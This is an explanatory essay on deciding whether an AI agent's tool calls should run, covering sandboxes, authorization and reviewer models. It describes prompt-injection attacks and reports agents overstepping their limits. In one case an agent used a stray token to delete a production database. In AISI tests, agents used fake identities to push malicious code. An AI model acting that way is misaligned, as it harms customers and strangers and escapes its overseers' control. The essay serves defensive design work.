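# What Decides Whether an AI Agent's Action Runs: Limits Beyond Prompts, Identity and Secret Storage

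## What instructions, identity checks and secret storage leave undecided

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calls tools and reads what the tools return. The tools are ordinary software, such as a search function, a database query, a command line or a payment service. A reader can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent with the same fault can delete a database or send money to the wrong person. Companies therefore write instructions for the model, give the agent an identity with limited access, and keep passwords away from it. These controls are useful, but they don't settle whether a particular action, given its details, should go ahead when the agent attempts it.

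The question becomes more urgent as agents gain more ways to act. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. A rising share of these tools make changes rather than only look up information.

### How an agent acts

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The prompt contains the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then generates text, which is either a final message to the user or a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. In Bolin's example, the user wants a diagram added to a project's README file, and the model requests the function "shell" with a command that prints the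 file. The harness, the program around the model, runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final message. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

A model's tool call is only text until another program acts on it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for a separate permission server, places its check at that point. In larger deployments, the harness sends the call to a gateway, a server through which the agent's tool calls must pass, and the gateway forwards it to the database or payment service. At least one program that is not a language model therefore handles the call between the proposal and the effect. A company can install an action check before the call takes effect. This is a step outside the acting model that decides whether a proposed tool call runs.

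For example, a shop might have a support agent that reads customer emails, looks up orders and issues refunds. The refund function takes the order number, the amount and the account that receives the money. A customer who paid $450 for ten kettles writes that one arrived cracked. The shop owes this customer $45, payable to the original card, but the model proposes a refund of $450 to an account number it found in the email.

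This call could have happened for two quite different reasons. The email might contain a line in white type stating that shop policy requires a full refund to the account below. This is prompt injection, in which someone gets an agent to follow their instructions by planting text in material it reads. Or there may be no attacker. The customer may have been angry and mentioned a new account, and the model may have tried to resolve the complaint more generously than anyone had permitted. That would be an overeager action, which helps with the user's task but goes beyond what the user authorised.

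### Four questions about one refund

The shop can ask four questions about this refund, and it uses a different mechanism to answer each one. What is the agent inclined to do? Who is the agent, and what may it access in general? Can it see or leak the credential? Should this refund, of this amount, to this account, run now?

Training and the system prompt, the standing instructions that the shop writes for the model, both shape what the agent tends to do. The prompt can state that refunds go only to the original card, and the model will usually comply, but nothing compels it to. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, calls safety training probabilistic because it shifts a model's behaviour overall without guaranteeing any single output. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to how language models work in *Prompt injection is not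 SQL injection*. A database can keep commands apart from data, but a language model receives both as one run of text and predicts what comes next. In his example, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and an applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model may treat that line as an instruction. He doubts that anyone will find a complete cure, and recommends limiting the system's actions with safeguards that do not depend on a language model.

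Uchibeke measured the difference in a live test with a $5,000 bounty. Under a permissive policy, attackers manipulated the model 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy, which a program outside the model enforced, a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts. Uchibeke designed the system being tested, and a strict enough policy can stop every attack by also refusing much of the legitimate work. Still, the contrast supports advice from specialists at Amazon and the SANS Institute, a security training body, reported in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*: "The model is never the control." The chipmaker NVIDIA similarly distinguishes behavioural controls from infrastructure controls.

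Authentication establishes who or what made a request, while authorization determines what that party may do. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the two because a system can get one right and the other wrong. Identifying the agent that sent a request does not show that the agent may perform this action for this person. In practice, most authorization consists of broad grants. A role such as "support" carries a set of rights. OAuth, the common standard for giving one service limited access to another, expresses rights as scopes, short labels attached to an access token.

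*Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026), from Auth0, which sells login and access software, illustrates the problem with broad grants. In its hypothetical example, a support agent's job is to make small goodwill refunds, but it holds the scope billing:write because the billing service offers nothing narrower. When a user asks for a full refund on a $10,000 order, the access layer doesn't block it. The kettle refund goes through for the same reason. The agent is the one the shop deployed, and issuing refunds is part of its work.

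The traditional remedy for excessive access is least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder formulated in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It holds that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges necessary for the job. The shop should apply it, for instance by withholding the right to cancel subscriptions, but it cannot withhold the right to refund from an agent whose job is refunds. Auth0 suggests thinking in terms of a narrower capability, such as billing.refund.issue_under_50_usd, but warns against putting such limits into scopes because the number of scopes would grow too large. Timing is another obstacle, because a scope is set when the token is issued, before the model writes the call that specifies the amount and the account.

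Secret storage addresses another danger, theft of the credential (the password, key or token that the payment service accepts as proof of access rights). A vault can hold the key, and a proxy can attach it to the outgoing request after the model has finished writing. As Auth0 points out, an attacker who then persuades the model to reveal its credentials gets nothing, because the model never had any. Tokens that expire within minutes reduce the damage from any leak. In the kettle case, however, no theft is needed, because the shop's own proxy attaches the key to a refund of $450 just as it does to one of $45. Auth0's recommended design would do better because the runtime checks the amount, any fraud flags and the agent's relationship to the order before it requests a token, a protection that doesn't depend on keeping the key secret.

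So a correctly instructed, correctly identified agent with no access to raw keys can still send $450 to a stranger. To prevent this, some program or person has to look at the refund itself. Uchibeke's proposal shows what the simplest version involves. It defines a function

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

where T is the tool call, P is a signed "passport" listing the agent's capabilities and limits, and Π is the policy. The result is a decision D (allow, deny or escalate to a human) and a log entry L. The function denies the call if the passport is inactive, if the agent lacks the capability, if no policy covers that capability, or if the verification behind the passport is too weak. It then applies the rules of the policy one by one. A sample refund policy has three, which deny the call when the amount exceeds the limit per transaction, when the currency is not on the list, or when the reason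 code is not on the list.

With a limit of $100, this check would block the $450 refund. It would not block a $45 refund to a stranger, because none of the three rules involves the receiving account. The shop can add a rule about accounts, but other relevant facts are harder to express as a single field. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) adds a test of whether the user's current request justifies the call. An agent may have rights to both read and export records because the organisation approves both for some workflows, but the current user may not want anything exported.

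### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

A case similar to the support agent's dates from about 1977. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. It belonged to Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to any file in its directory, SYSX, so that it could record statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could choose where the compiler wrote optional debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

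Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from Tymshare to write the statistics and from the user to write the debugging output, but it could not indicate which authority it was using. The obvious fixes did not work well. If the compiler refused all output files in other directories, it would break a useful feature. If it refused the billing file by name, programmers would have to change the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. The conditions for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". A new system call let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

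Security engineers call this arrangement ambient authority. A program names an object and an operation, and the system decides whether to grant the request by checking which program is asking, without considering whom it is acting for. In the shop example, the model specifies an order, an amount and an account, and the proxy supplies the power to pay. Hiding the key from the model does not change this, and arguably makes the authority more fully ambient, since the model now uses authority it cannot see.

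Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not direct output to it.

Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which untrusted content uses the authority of a legitimate user. David C accepts the comparison but considers the agent's position worse. A programmer can rewrite a compiler to keep its two authorities apart, but a language model reads the shop's instructions and a stranger's email as one text and cannot reliably separate them. He therefore calls such models "inherently confusable". He cites a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information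 from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The rule is safe, but it removes much of the reason for having the agent, because once the shop's agent has read a customer's email, it can do only what the customer can do, which is ask for a refund.

### Is this simply authorization?

Practitioners disagree about what to call the decision on a single refund. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, regards it as authorization at the right place. A model can affect the world only through the program that runs its tool calls, and *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* concludes that "what you need at this boundary is authorization". AWS says the decision should cover each call and its conditions, and should be made outside both the agent and the tools. It writes the rules in Cedar, a language for access rules. In its customer guidance, *AGENTSEC02-BP01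 Implement tool authorization*, one example is a clinician who may reschedule appointments only for patients in their own panel. *A Policy-Aware Agent Loop with Cedar and OpenClaw* (2026) also treats the decision as authorization, and moves it from a single gate into the agent's loop, where it applies to every tool call.

Earlier work in the field largely supports Amazon's position. Saltzer and Schroeder considered a file that users may open only on weekdays between 9 and 4, and another that users can change only if two of them agree. Their principle of complete mediation requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorised. They also warned designers to be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. An OAuth token with a broad scope is arguably such a remembered result.

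Others treat the decision about whether a call runs as a separate layer. Auth0 distinguishes identity, authorization and "execution enforcement". Authorization determines which capabilities an identity has, and execution enforcement determines whether policy permits a specific call with its content. *Authorization use cases* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, calls what an agent may do in principle "grant layer authority" and describes it as the main focus of the core OAuth framework. Uchibeke keeps the word authorization but complains that agents have "passwords but no permission slips", because existing identity standards establish who an agent is but not what it may do in each call.

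Amazon has the better case on the definition, since authorization has long been able to cover individual acts and their circumstances. But the other camp fairly describes ordinary practice. A team that has configured roles and scopes will tell its managers that it has dealt with authorization, and the $450 refund will still go through. Part of the disagreement is also about substance. If the customer is lying and the kettle was never cracked, a $45 refund to the original card would satisfy every rule the shop is likely to write and still be a mistake. Whether an agent should do something it is permitted to do can depend on facts and purposes that no rule mentions. It is an open question how much of that judgement a shop can put into rules and how much it must leave to a second model or a person.

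### What a check needs in order to hold

Under either name, the check is useless if the agent can get around it. The standard account of how to prevent that comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences aimed to keep outsiders out, whereas the report concentrated on a malicious user who has legitimate access and can run programs. An agent influenced by a planted instruction is in much the same position, because it too has logged in properly.

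The report proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what is allowed. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter it can abolish the protection.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs can skip it, those programs become part of the security apparatus and need the same scrutiny.
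- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

Anderson tested a Honeywell system of the day against these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the system suspended this confinement whenever the supervisor program worked on the user's behalf. If the supervisor itself is treated as the monitor, then the monitor consisted of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

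Agents have much the same problems. A gateway that checks refunds achieves little if the agent can also contact the payment service directly from a command line. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which limits the files, programs and network addresses the agent's code can reach, applies only to the built-in shell tool, so tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. Uchibeke's guarantees likewise hold only if the harness calls the check before each action. A set of numeric comparisons is small and easy to analyse completely, unlike a model judge, which is a second language model that reads a proposed action and allows or blocks it.

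Saltzer and Schroeder recommend that access depend on explicit permission, so a call that no rule covers is refused. Design mistakes in such a system tend to block legitimate access, and users soon complain. If a system instead allows everything except listed exceptions, a mistake tends to grant access wrongly and may go unnoticed for years.

The earlier protections are still necessary. Anderson's design assumes that other mechanisms reliably authenticate every user, provide physical security and protect communications. An action check for a support agent depends on such mechanisms too. For example, a rule that limits refunds to the customer's own orders is useless if the shop does not know who the customer is.

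### Two kinds of error

A reference monitor enforces whatever rules it is given, including bad ones. A check's false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Because these rates have different denominators and dangerous actions are usually rare, even a check with a low false-positive rate can block more harmless actions than dangerous ones. Suppose the support agent proposes 10,000 refunds in a month, of which 20 are dangerous, and the check has a false-negative rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The check will let through two dangerous refunds and block the other 18, along with about 100 harmless ones. An employee who reviews the blocked refunds will find that more than five out of six were legitimate.

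A deterministic rule is predictable because it gives the same verdict every time for the same request and recorded state, even when that verdict is wrong. For example, if the shop lowered its limit from $100 to $40, the rule would block the $45 refund to the stranger's account, but it would also block the $45 refund that the shop owes the customer with the cracked kettle.

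## Two incidents in 2026 where agents had the access but not the authority

The refund for the cracked kettle is an invented example, but two real incidents in 2026 had much the same structure. In April, a coding agent deleted the production database that a company's customers depended on. In July, agents being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In both cases, other computers accepted the agents' requests as valid, although nobody had authorised the actions.

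Both incidents arose from a gap between what an agent can reach and what its task authorises. An agent's reach is every action that would take effect if the agent tried it. This includes actions through tokens it finds and accounts it can open for itself, so its reach is often wider than any written list of its permissions. Its authority is what the person who set the task asked for or would accept as part of the job. An organisation can shrink the gap beforehand by removing access, or it can check each action when the agent attempts it.

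### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms and similar businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, posted the main account of the deletion, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, about 30 hours afterwards.

On Friday 24 April, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, the copy of the system where developers try out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files, at the company's cloud provider, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The agent looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single command-line request with the operation "volumeDelete"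 and the volume's identifier. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

On Saturday morning customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. He spent the day helping the firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it cited two of its written instructions, one never to guess and the other not to run destructive git commands unless the user explicitly requested them (git is the program developers use to track versions of their code). Crane says these rules match Cursor's documented system prompt and his own project's settings, and he treats the reply as a confession.

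Software could not have saved the database by enforcing either rule. No program can test whether a model is guessing. A program could easily block destructive git commands, but the deletion was a request to a cloud provider, not a git command, so it would have gone through. Moving a rule from the prompt into a software check helps only if the rule covers the operation that does the damage.

The confession is weak evidence about causes. Alvim (2026) says in *Bad Vibes* that an agent can no more confess than a beetle walking on a keyboard can. The model wrote its explanation after the event, in answer to a question that presupposed a fault, and the explanation may not describe what produced the request. The request itself, the source of the token and the absence of any instruction to delete are stronger evidence. Alvim also accuses Crane of shifting the blame for his own decisions onto the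 software. That is partly fair, because PocketOS had left a powerful token in an ordinary file, and a vault would have kept the agent from getting it.

### What the token allowed and what Railway required

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses that lead to his company's services. He writes that nothing warned him it could also delete volumes. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explaining that the request carried a valid token and that Railway's API, the interface programs use to send it instructions, treated the request like one from any deployment script. Authentication therefore worked as designed, and so did authorization, given the token's access.

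The two men disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane says every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it permits everything. Abdelwahab replies that PocketOS's token covered a whole account, and that Railway also offers tokens limited to one workspace, one project, or even one environment within a project. He concedes that Railway's process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

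Crane seems to be wrong that no narrower tokens existed, but he has a point about their design. The three kinds of token differ in how much of the account they cover, and Abdelwahab does not describe any of them as limited to particular operations. A token for managing the production system's domains has to cover production, so it may also let someone delete the production database. Railway offers finer permissions through OAuth, but it designed them for outside applications acting on a user's behalf. After the incident, one customer wrote that scoped keys "would be nice" in a thread sungkhum had started on Railway's user forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*

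Poor scoping is still the best single explanation of this incident. A token that worked only for domains, or only in staging, would have prevented the deletion even with no check on the individual call. But a company that relies on scoping has to get it right for every token an agent might find, including ones an employee created years earlier for another purpose. A rule about deleting production databases has to be right in only one place, where all deletions arrive.

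Railway already had such a protection on its dashboard, the website for customers. People who deleted a volume there had 48 hours to change their minds. But deletion requests that programs sent through the API took effect immediately and required no confirmation, so in Anderson's terms, the mechanism was not always invoked.

Backups limited the permanent loss but did little to reduce the disruption. Crane concluded that his recent backups had been deleted with the volume, and he quoted Railway's documentation, which states that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer, that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster, and that it recovered all the data. Railway's account is more reliable on the outcome, because Crane wrote before the recovery and Tom's Hardware also reports that he got his data back.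 But for more than 30 hours Railway could not tell him whether recovery was possible, and the rental firms had to work that Saturday without the records.

### Where a check could have stopped the deletion

Cursor's harness handled the command before it ran, so it could have checked it. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as saying that "Destructive Guardrails" can stop calls affecting production, but they did not stop this one. The harness could have searched the command for words such as "delete", although a script can make the same request without the word appearing there. It could also have asked Crane to approve any command that contacted Railway. The harness has the advantage of holding the conversation, so a check there can compare an action with what the user asked for.

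Every deletion has to pass through Railway's servers, whichever program sends it. The servers can also look up whether a volume's identifier belongs to production or staging, which neither a person nor a model can tell from the identifier alone. They do not have the conversation, but a rule there would not depend on the user's purpose. It could refuse to delete any production volume until a person confirmed through a separate channel. Crane proposes this, with confirmation by text message or email, and it would work as long as the agent could not read the messages.

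Railway chose a different remedy, announcing in its changelog of 1 May that deletions through the API now have the same 48-hour delay as those in the dashboard (Railway, 2026). The delay gives people time to reverse a deletion, but it is not an action check, because Railway still accepts the agent's request. It would have been enough at PocketOS, where Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. The remedy suits deletions in particular, because a provider cannot call back customer records that an agent has already sent to someone else.

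Abdelwahab also recommends that agents connect through Railway's gateway, which offers a fixed set of tools, issues short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which projects the agent may manage. He writes that this makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue", but the design doesn't guarantee that. Although a fixed set of tools limits which operations an agent can request, the agent can still use a permitted tool for the wrong purpose, as in the kettle refund. An agent with a command line can also bypass the gateway if it finds a token on disk.

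### 122 runs at the AI Security Institute

AISI is a government body that tests what advanced AI models can do, including whether criminals could use them for cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, for instance by finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. The agents worked inside virtual machines that isolated them from AISI's other systems.

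The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity, to measure the models' full abilities.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer, one of the people who look after the project, to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, although some of the actions had limited effects. Its figures, together with the count of nine Mythos 5 runs in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), give the following breakdown:

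| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. These percentages are poor estimates of how often each model would overstep elsewhere, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions also came from a single long effort by one agent.

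### An open network and a late alarm

Credential scoping, the best explanation for the PocketOS incident, does not explain this one. In the main case, the agent opened its own accounts on a public website, so it did not depend on any token from AISI. Backups would not have helped either, because AISI could not restore a stranger's computer or withdraw a message that someone had already read.

The sandbox of virtual machines around the agents worked as designed. AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of it or attack the institute's systems. But the sandbox protected only AISI, because the agents had open access to the internet. Willison (2026), a software developer, was surprised that AISI had run the agents without any network limits. With the filters also off, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets.

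The overly broad network access is therefore the strongest explanation. Without a route to the outside world, none of the 19 actions could have happened. But closing the network entirely would also have stopped agents from fetching tools, which was why AISI had opened it. A list of approved websites would only partly solve this. GitHub, where the main case took place, offers software to download, but also lets users send code and messages to strangers. A check would have to examine the request as well as the address, allowing downloads but refusing new accounts and posts. It would not have to judge the agent's motives, because the task did not require the agent to post anything.

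The classifiers might also have blocked some of the actions, since developers build them to stop dangerous cyber activity, but these runs don't show how many.

AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and it stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But it had no monitoring that followed the test as it ran. The main case lasted more than 34 hours, according to a timeline that Willison reproduces from AISI's technical report, so a person watching the agent would have had plenty of time to intervene. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. Live monitoring can interrupt a long campaign, but a fast and destructive action needs a check beforehand or a delay like Railway's.

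The last safeguard was the caution of people outside the test. A maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it has since tightened internet access, added monitoring during runs and revised the design of its tests, which allowed it to resume most of them by 1 October.

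### How much of the fault lies with the models

One objection to focusing on networks and tokens is that a better model would not have misbehaved, and there is good evidence that the model mattered. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the AISI test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently used invalid arguments to conclude that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. In a review of other security incidents, one of which also involved Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model seemed to be an outlier on tests of biased reasoning and recklessness, but could not trace the biased reasoning to a single cause in training.

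Replacing Mythos 5 would probably have reduced the number of incidents, but it would not have removed the problem, because Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers. Newer models are not reliably better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that this OpenAI model attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, again with its classifiers off. There is no comparable evidence for PocketOS, because a single deletion does not show how often Claude Opus 4.6 would do the same. Crane points out that he was using Anthropic's flagship model, so he had not chosen a cheap and careless one.

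In both incidents, the agents met an obstacle on the authorised route. The PocketOS agent faced a credential mismatch. In some of the AISI runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards solutions that break the rules, but notes that some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed. After a check refuses a request, the agent still has an unfinished task and may look for another way to complete it, so the check needs to cover the alternatives or pass the problem to a person.

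AISI had not told its agents to refrain from using the internet against real people, and clearer instructions might have helped. It was previously unclear whether models with safety training needed that instruction. PocketOS had written down its rules but still lost its database. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), Australian government guidance published in November, warns organisations that test agents for cybersecurity work not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI (2026) now agrees that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly.

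In the simulations, Mythos 5 could often recognise that an attack would harm real people when the researchers asked it directly, even though it went ahead with the attack while pursuing its task. A second model asked only that question might therefore catch harmful actions that the acting model would take. Järviniemi and colleagues did not set out to test such a judge, and it could accept the same bad justifications if it read the acting model's reasoning.

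## A sandbox with a reviewer at its edge: OpenAI Codex and NVIDIA OpenShell

Most commands a coding agent runs are no riskier than listing files or running tests, so judging each one would be slow and mostly pointless. A sandbox avoids this by limiting in advance what the agent's code can reach. Actions within those limits run without review, and only an action that would cross them needs a decision.

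OpenAI's Codex works this way, and since April 2026 a second model can make the decision at the boundary instead of the user. OpenShell, an open-source runtime (the environment in which a program executes) from NVIDIA, uses similar operating system features but places the harness inside the boundary along with the agent's commands.

### Limits that every program inherits

A program can open a file or a network connection only through the operating system, and a sandbox makes the operating system block certain requests, whatever their purpose. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that in Codex the limits also apply to any program the agent's commands start, such as git, a package installer or a test runner.

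This is useful because it is often hard to tell from a command's text what it will do. A one-line command that runs a project's tests may execute thousands of lines of code that nobody has read. If that code tries to delete a file outside the permitted folders, the sandbox will still stop it.

By default, Codex can write only to its workspace (the current project folder and some temporary directories), and its commands have no network access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists a few folders inside the workspace that stay read-only, including .git, which holds the project's version history, and .codex, which holds Codex's own settings. An agent that could edit its own settings might loosen its limits, and the sandbox would then fail Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof.

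A user who needs the network can turn it on and send the traffic through a proxy, which blocks every destination that no rule allows. Deny rules always override allow rules. But the proxy is off by default, so turning on only the network gives the agent's commands unrestricted network access. Address rules are also vulnerable to DNS rebinding, in which a permitted name starts pointing to a different machine after the check. OpenAI says its protection reduces this risk without eliminating it, and advises anyone who expects such attacks to add controls at a lower layer of the network.

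Codex restricts reading much less than writing. The agent can usually open a file of secrets unless someone has marked it unreadable. A Codex agent at PocketOS might therefore also have found the stray token, but with default settings it would have needed permission to contact Railway.

### Codex's modes and approval policies

Codex has one setting for the boundary and another for what happens there. The sandbox mode can be read-only, workspace-write or danger-full-access, which removes the boundary. The approval policy can be "untrusted", which makes Codex ask before any command outside a small trusted set, "on-request", which makes it ask when it needs to leave the sandbox, or "never". OpenAI documents these combinations, among others:

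| Sandbox mode and approval policy | What runs without asking | What needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| read-only, on-request | Reading files | Edits, commands and network access |
| read-only, never | Reading files | Nothing, because other actions simply fail |
| workspace-write, on-request | Reading, edits and commands inside the workspace | Edits elsewhere and network access |
| workspace-write, untrusted | Reading and edits inside the workspace, plus known-safe commands | All other commands |
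| danger-full-access, never | Everything | Nothing |

Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that when he joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows, so users had to either approve nearly every command, even reads, or give the agent full access.

A sandbox reduces the number of approval requests, but people still try to avoid the ones that remain. Codex lets users write rules that allow any command with a certain beginning to run outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command starting with "python". Since a Python script can do almost anything the user can do, this rule more or less removes the boundary. One person had allowed Codex to start another copy of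 itself with no sandbox and no approvals.

OpenAI's security team gives its own staff less freedom. OpenAI (2026) describes central requirements that users cannot override and that rule out full access. The network policy allows expected addresses, blocks pastebin.com, a site where anyone can post text, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The sample command rules are narrow. One lets the agent view and list proposed code changes on GitHub without asking, but does not cover merging them.

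### A request to leave the sandbox

Suppose a developer asks Codex to repair a failing test, and the repair needs a package from the internet. The sandbox blocks the download, so Codex asks to run the installation command with network access. Under the on-request policy, Codex normally waits for the developer to answer. With Auto-review on, it instead sends the request to a reviewer, a separate Codex agent that only decides whether the action should run.

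OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The writable folders and network settings stay unchanged, and the reviewer gets only requests that would otherwise have gone to a person. These include blocked downloads, edits outside the workspace, visits to new websites in the agent's browser, and calls to outside tools with declared side effects.

OpenAI has trained the main agent to finish the user's task, which, according to Trębacz and colleagues, creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. OpenAI therefore gives the decision to a separate reviewer model, which does not have to finish the task.

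The reviewer receives the exact request and a compact transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results. It can look up missing facts without changing anything, though it rarely does. Codex withholds the main agent's hidden reasoning, which should make the reviewer less likely to adopt the agent's bad justifications. But the agent can still try to justify its action in its visible messages, and a tool result can contain a planted instruction.

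The reviewer then assesses the action's risk. Low- and medium-risk actions can run if the policy allows them. A high-risk action also needs sufficient authorisation from the user and must not match any rule that forbids it, so Codex can delete a folder if the user explicitly asks it to. The policy forbids all critical-risk actions. If the reviewer does not return a readable answer, or takes too long, the action does not run.

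After a refusal, Codex gives the main agent the reviewer's reasons and tells it not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise has to stop and ask the user. Because that instruction is only text in a prompt, OpenAI has also made Codex end the turn after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, whether or not the agent cooperates. The user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of the identical action, and the reviewer can refuse again if the policy does not let users waive that kind of refusal.

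At PocketOS, a reviewer like this would have seen a request to delete a volume, a token from an unrelated file, and no message asking for a deletion. OpenAI's policy covers both destructive actions and searching for credentials, so the reviewer would probably have refused. But if the developer had earlier allowed every command beginning with "curl", a common program for sending web requests, the reviewer would never have received the request. OpenAI's documentation warns against this rule and recommends adjusting the sandbox's limits when routine work causes too many reviews.

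### What OpenAI measured

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the system with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After the denials, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. OpenAI says the reviewer usually cuts interruptions by a factor of roughly 200, though the ratios depend on the environment and the sandbox's settings.

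These counts show that the reviewer seldom gets in the way, but they don't show whether it stops the right things. Real traffic contains too few dangerous actions to measure that, so the team built synthetic ones:

| Test | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions: unintended data transfers, weakened security, irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets, uploading data | 99.3% |
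| Prompt injection including destructive deletions and data tampering | 90.2% |
| MonitoringBench (hard version), where one rejected action counts as catching the whole run | 96.1% |

The 99.3% figure is the most impressive, but it excludes deletions and tampering. Including them lowers the rate by nine points, so the reviewer must have caught less than 90.2% of the attacks in those two categories. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because they were not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with those decisions. If so, the test overstates the reviewer's failures. The weakness is still relevant because the failure at PocketOS was a deletion.

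For overeager actions, where there is no attacker, the false-negative rate is 9.7%. This is hard to convert into a number of real accidents, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose all seven denials in the illustration were correct, and the reviewer missed real dangers as often as synthetic overeager ones. It would then have approved fewer than one dangerous action among the 713, or about 750 over ten million actions.

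The false-positive rate also looks low. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved in March 2026, which suggests that it blocks about 0.9% of harmless requests. This estimate assumes that the users' approvals were correct, but the same researchers say that users sometimes approve commands without understanding the consequences, so the reviewer may have been right to block some of those requests.

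The figures are for a reviewer based on GPT-5.4 Thinking, running at a low reasoning level. In OpenAI's tests, more powerful models were better at detecting risks and working out what the user wanted, so a newer reviewer may do better. But the models that act as agents have also improved, and a stronger agent could be better at writing a request that looks harmless.

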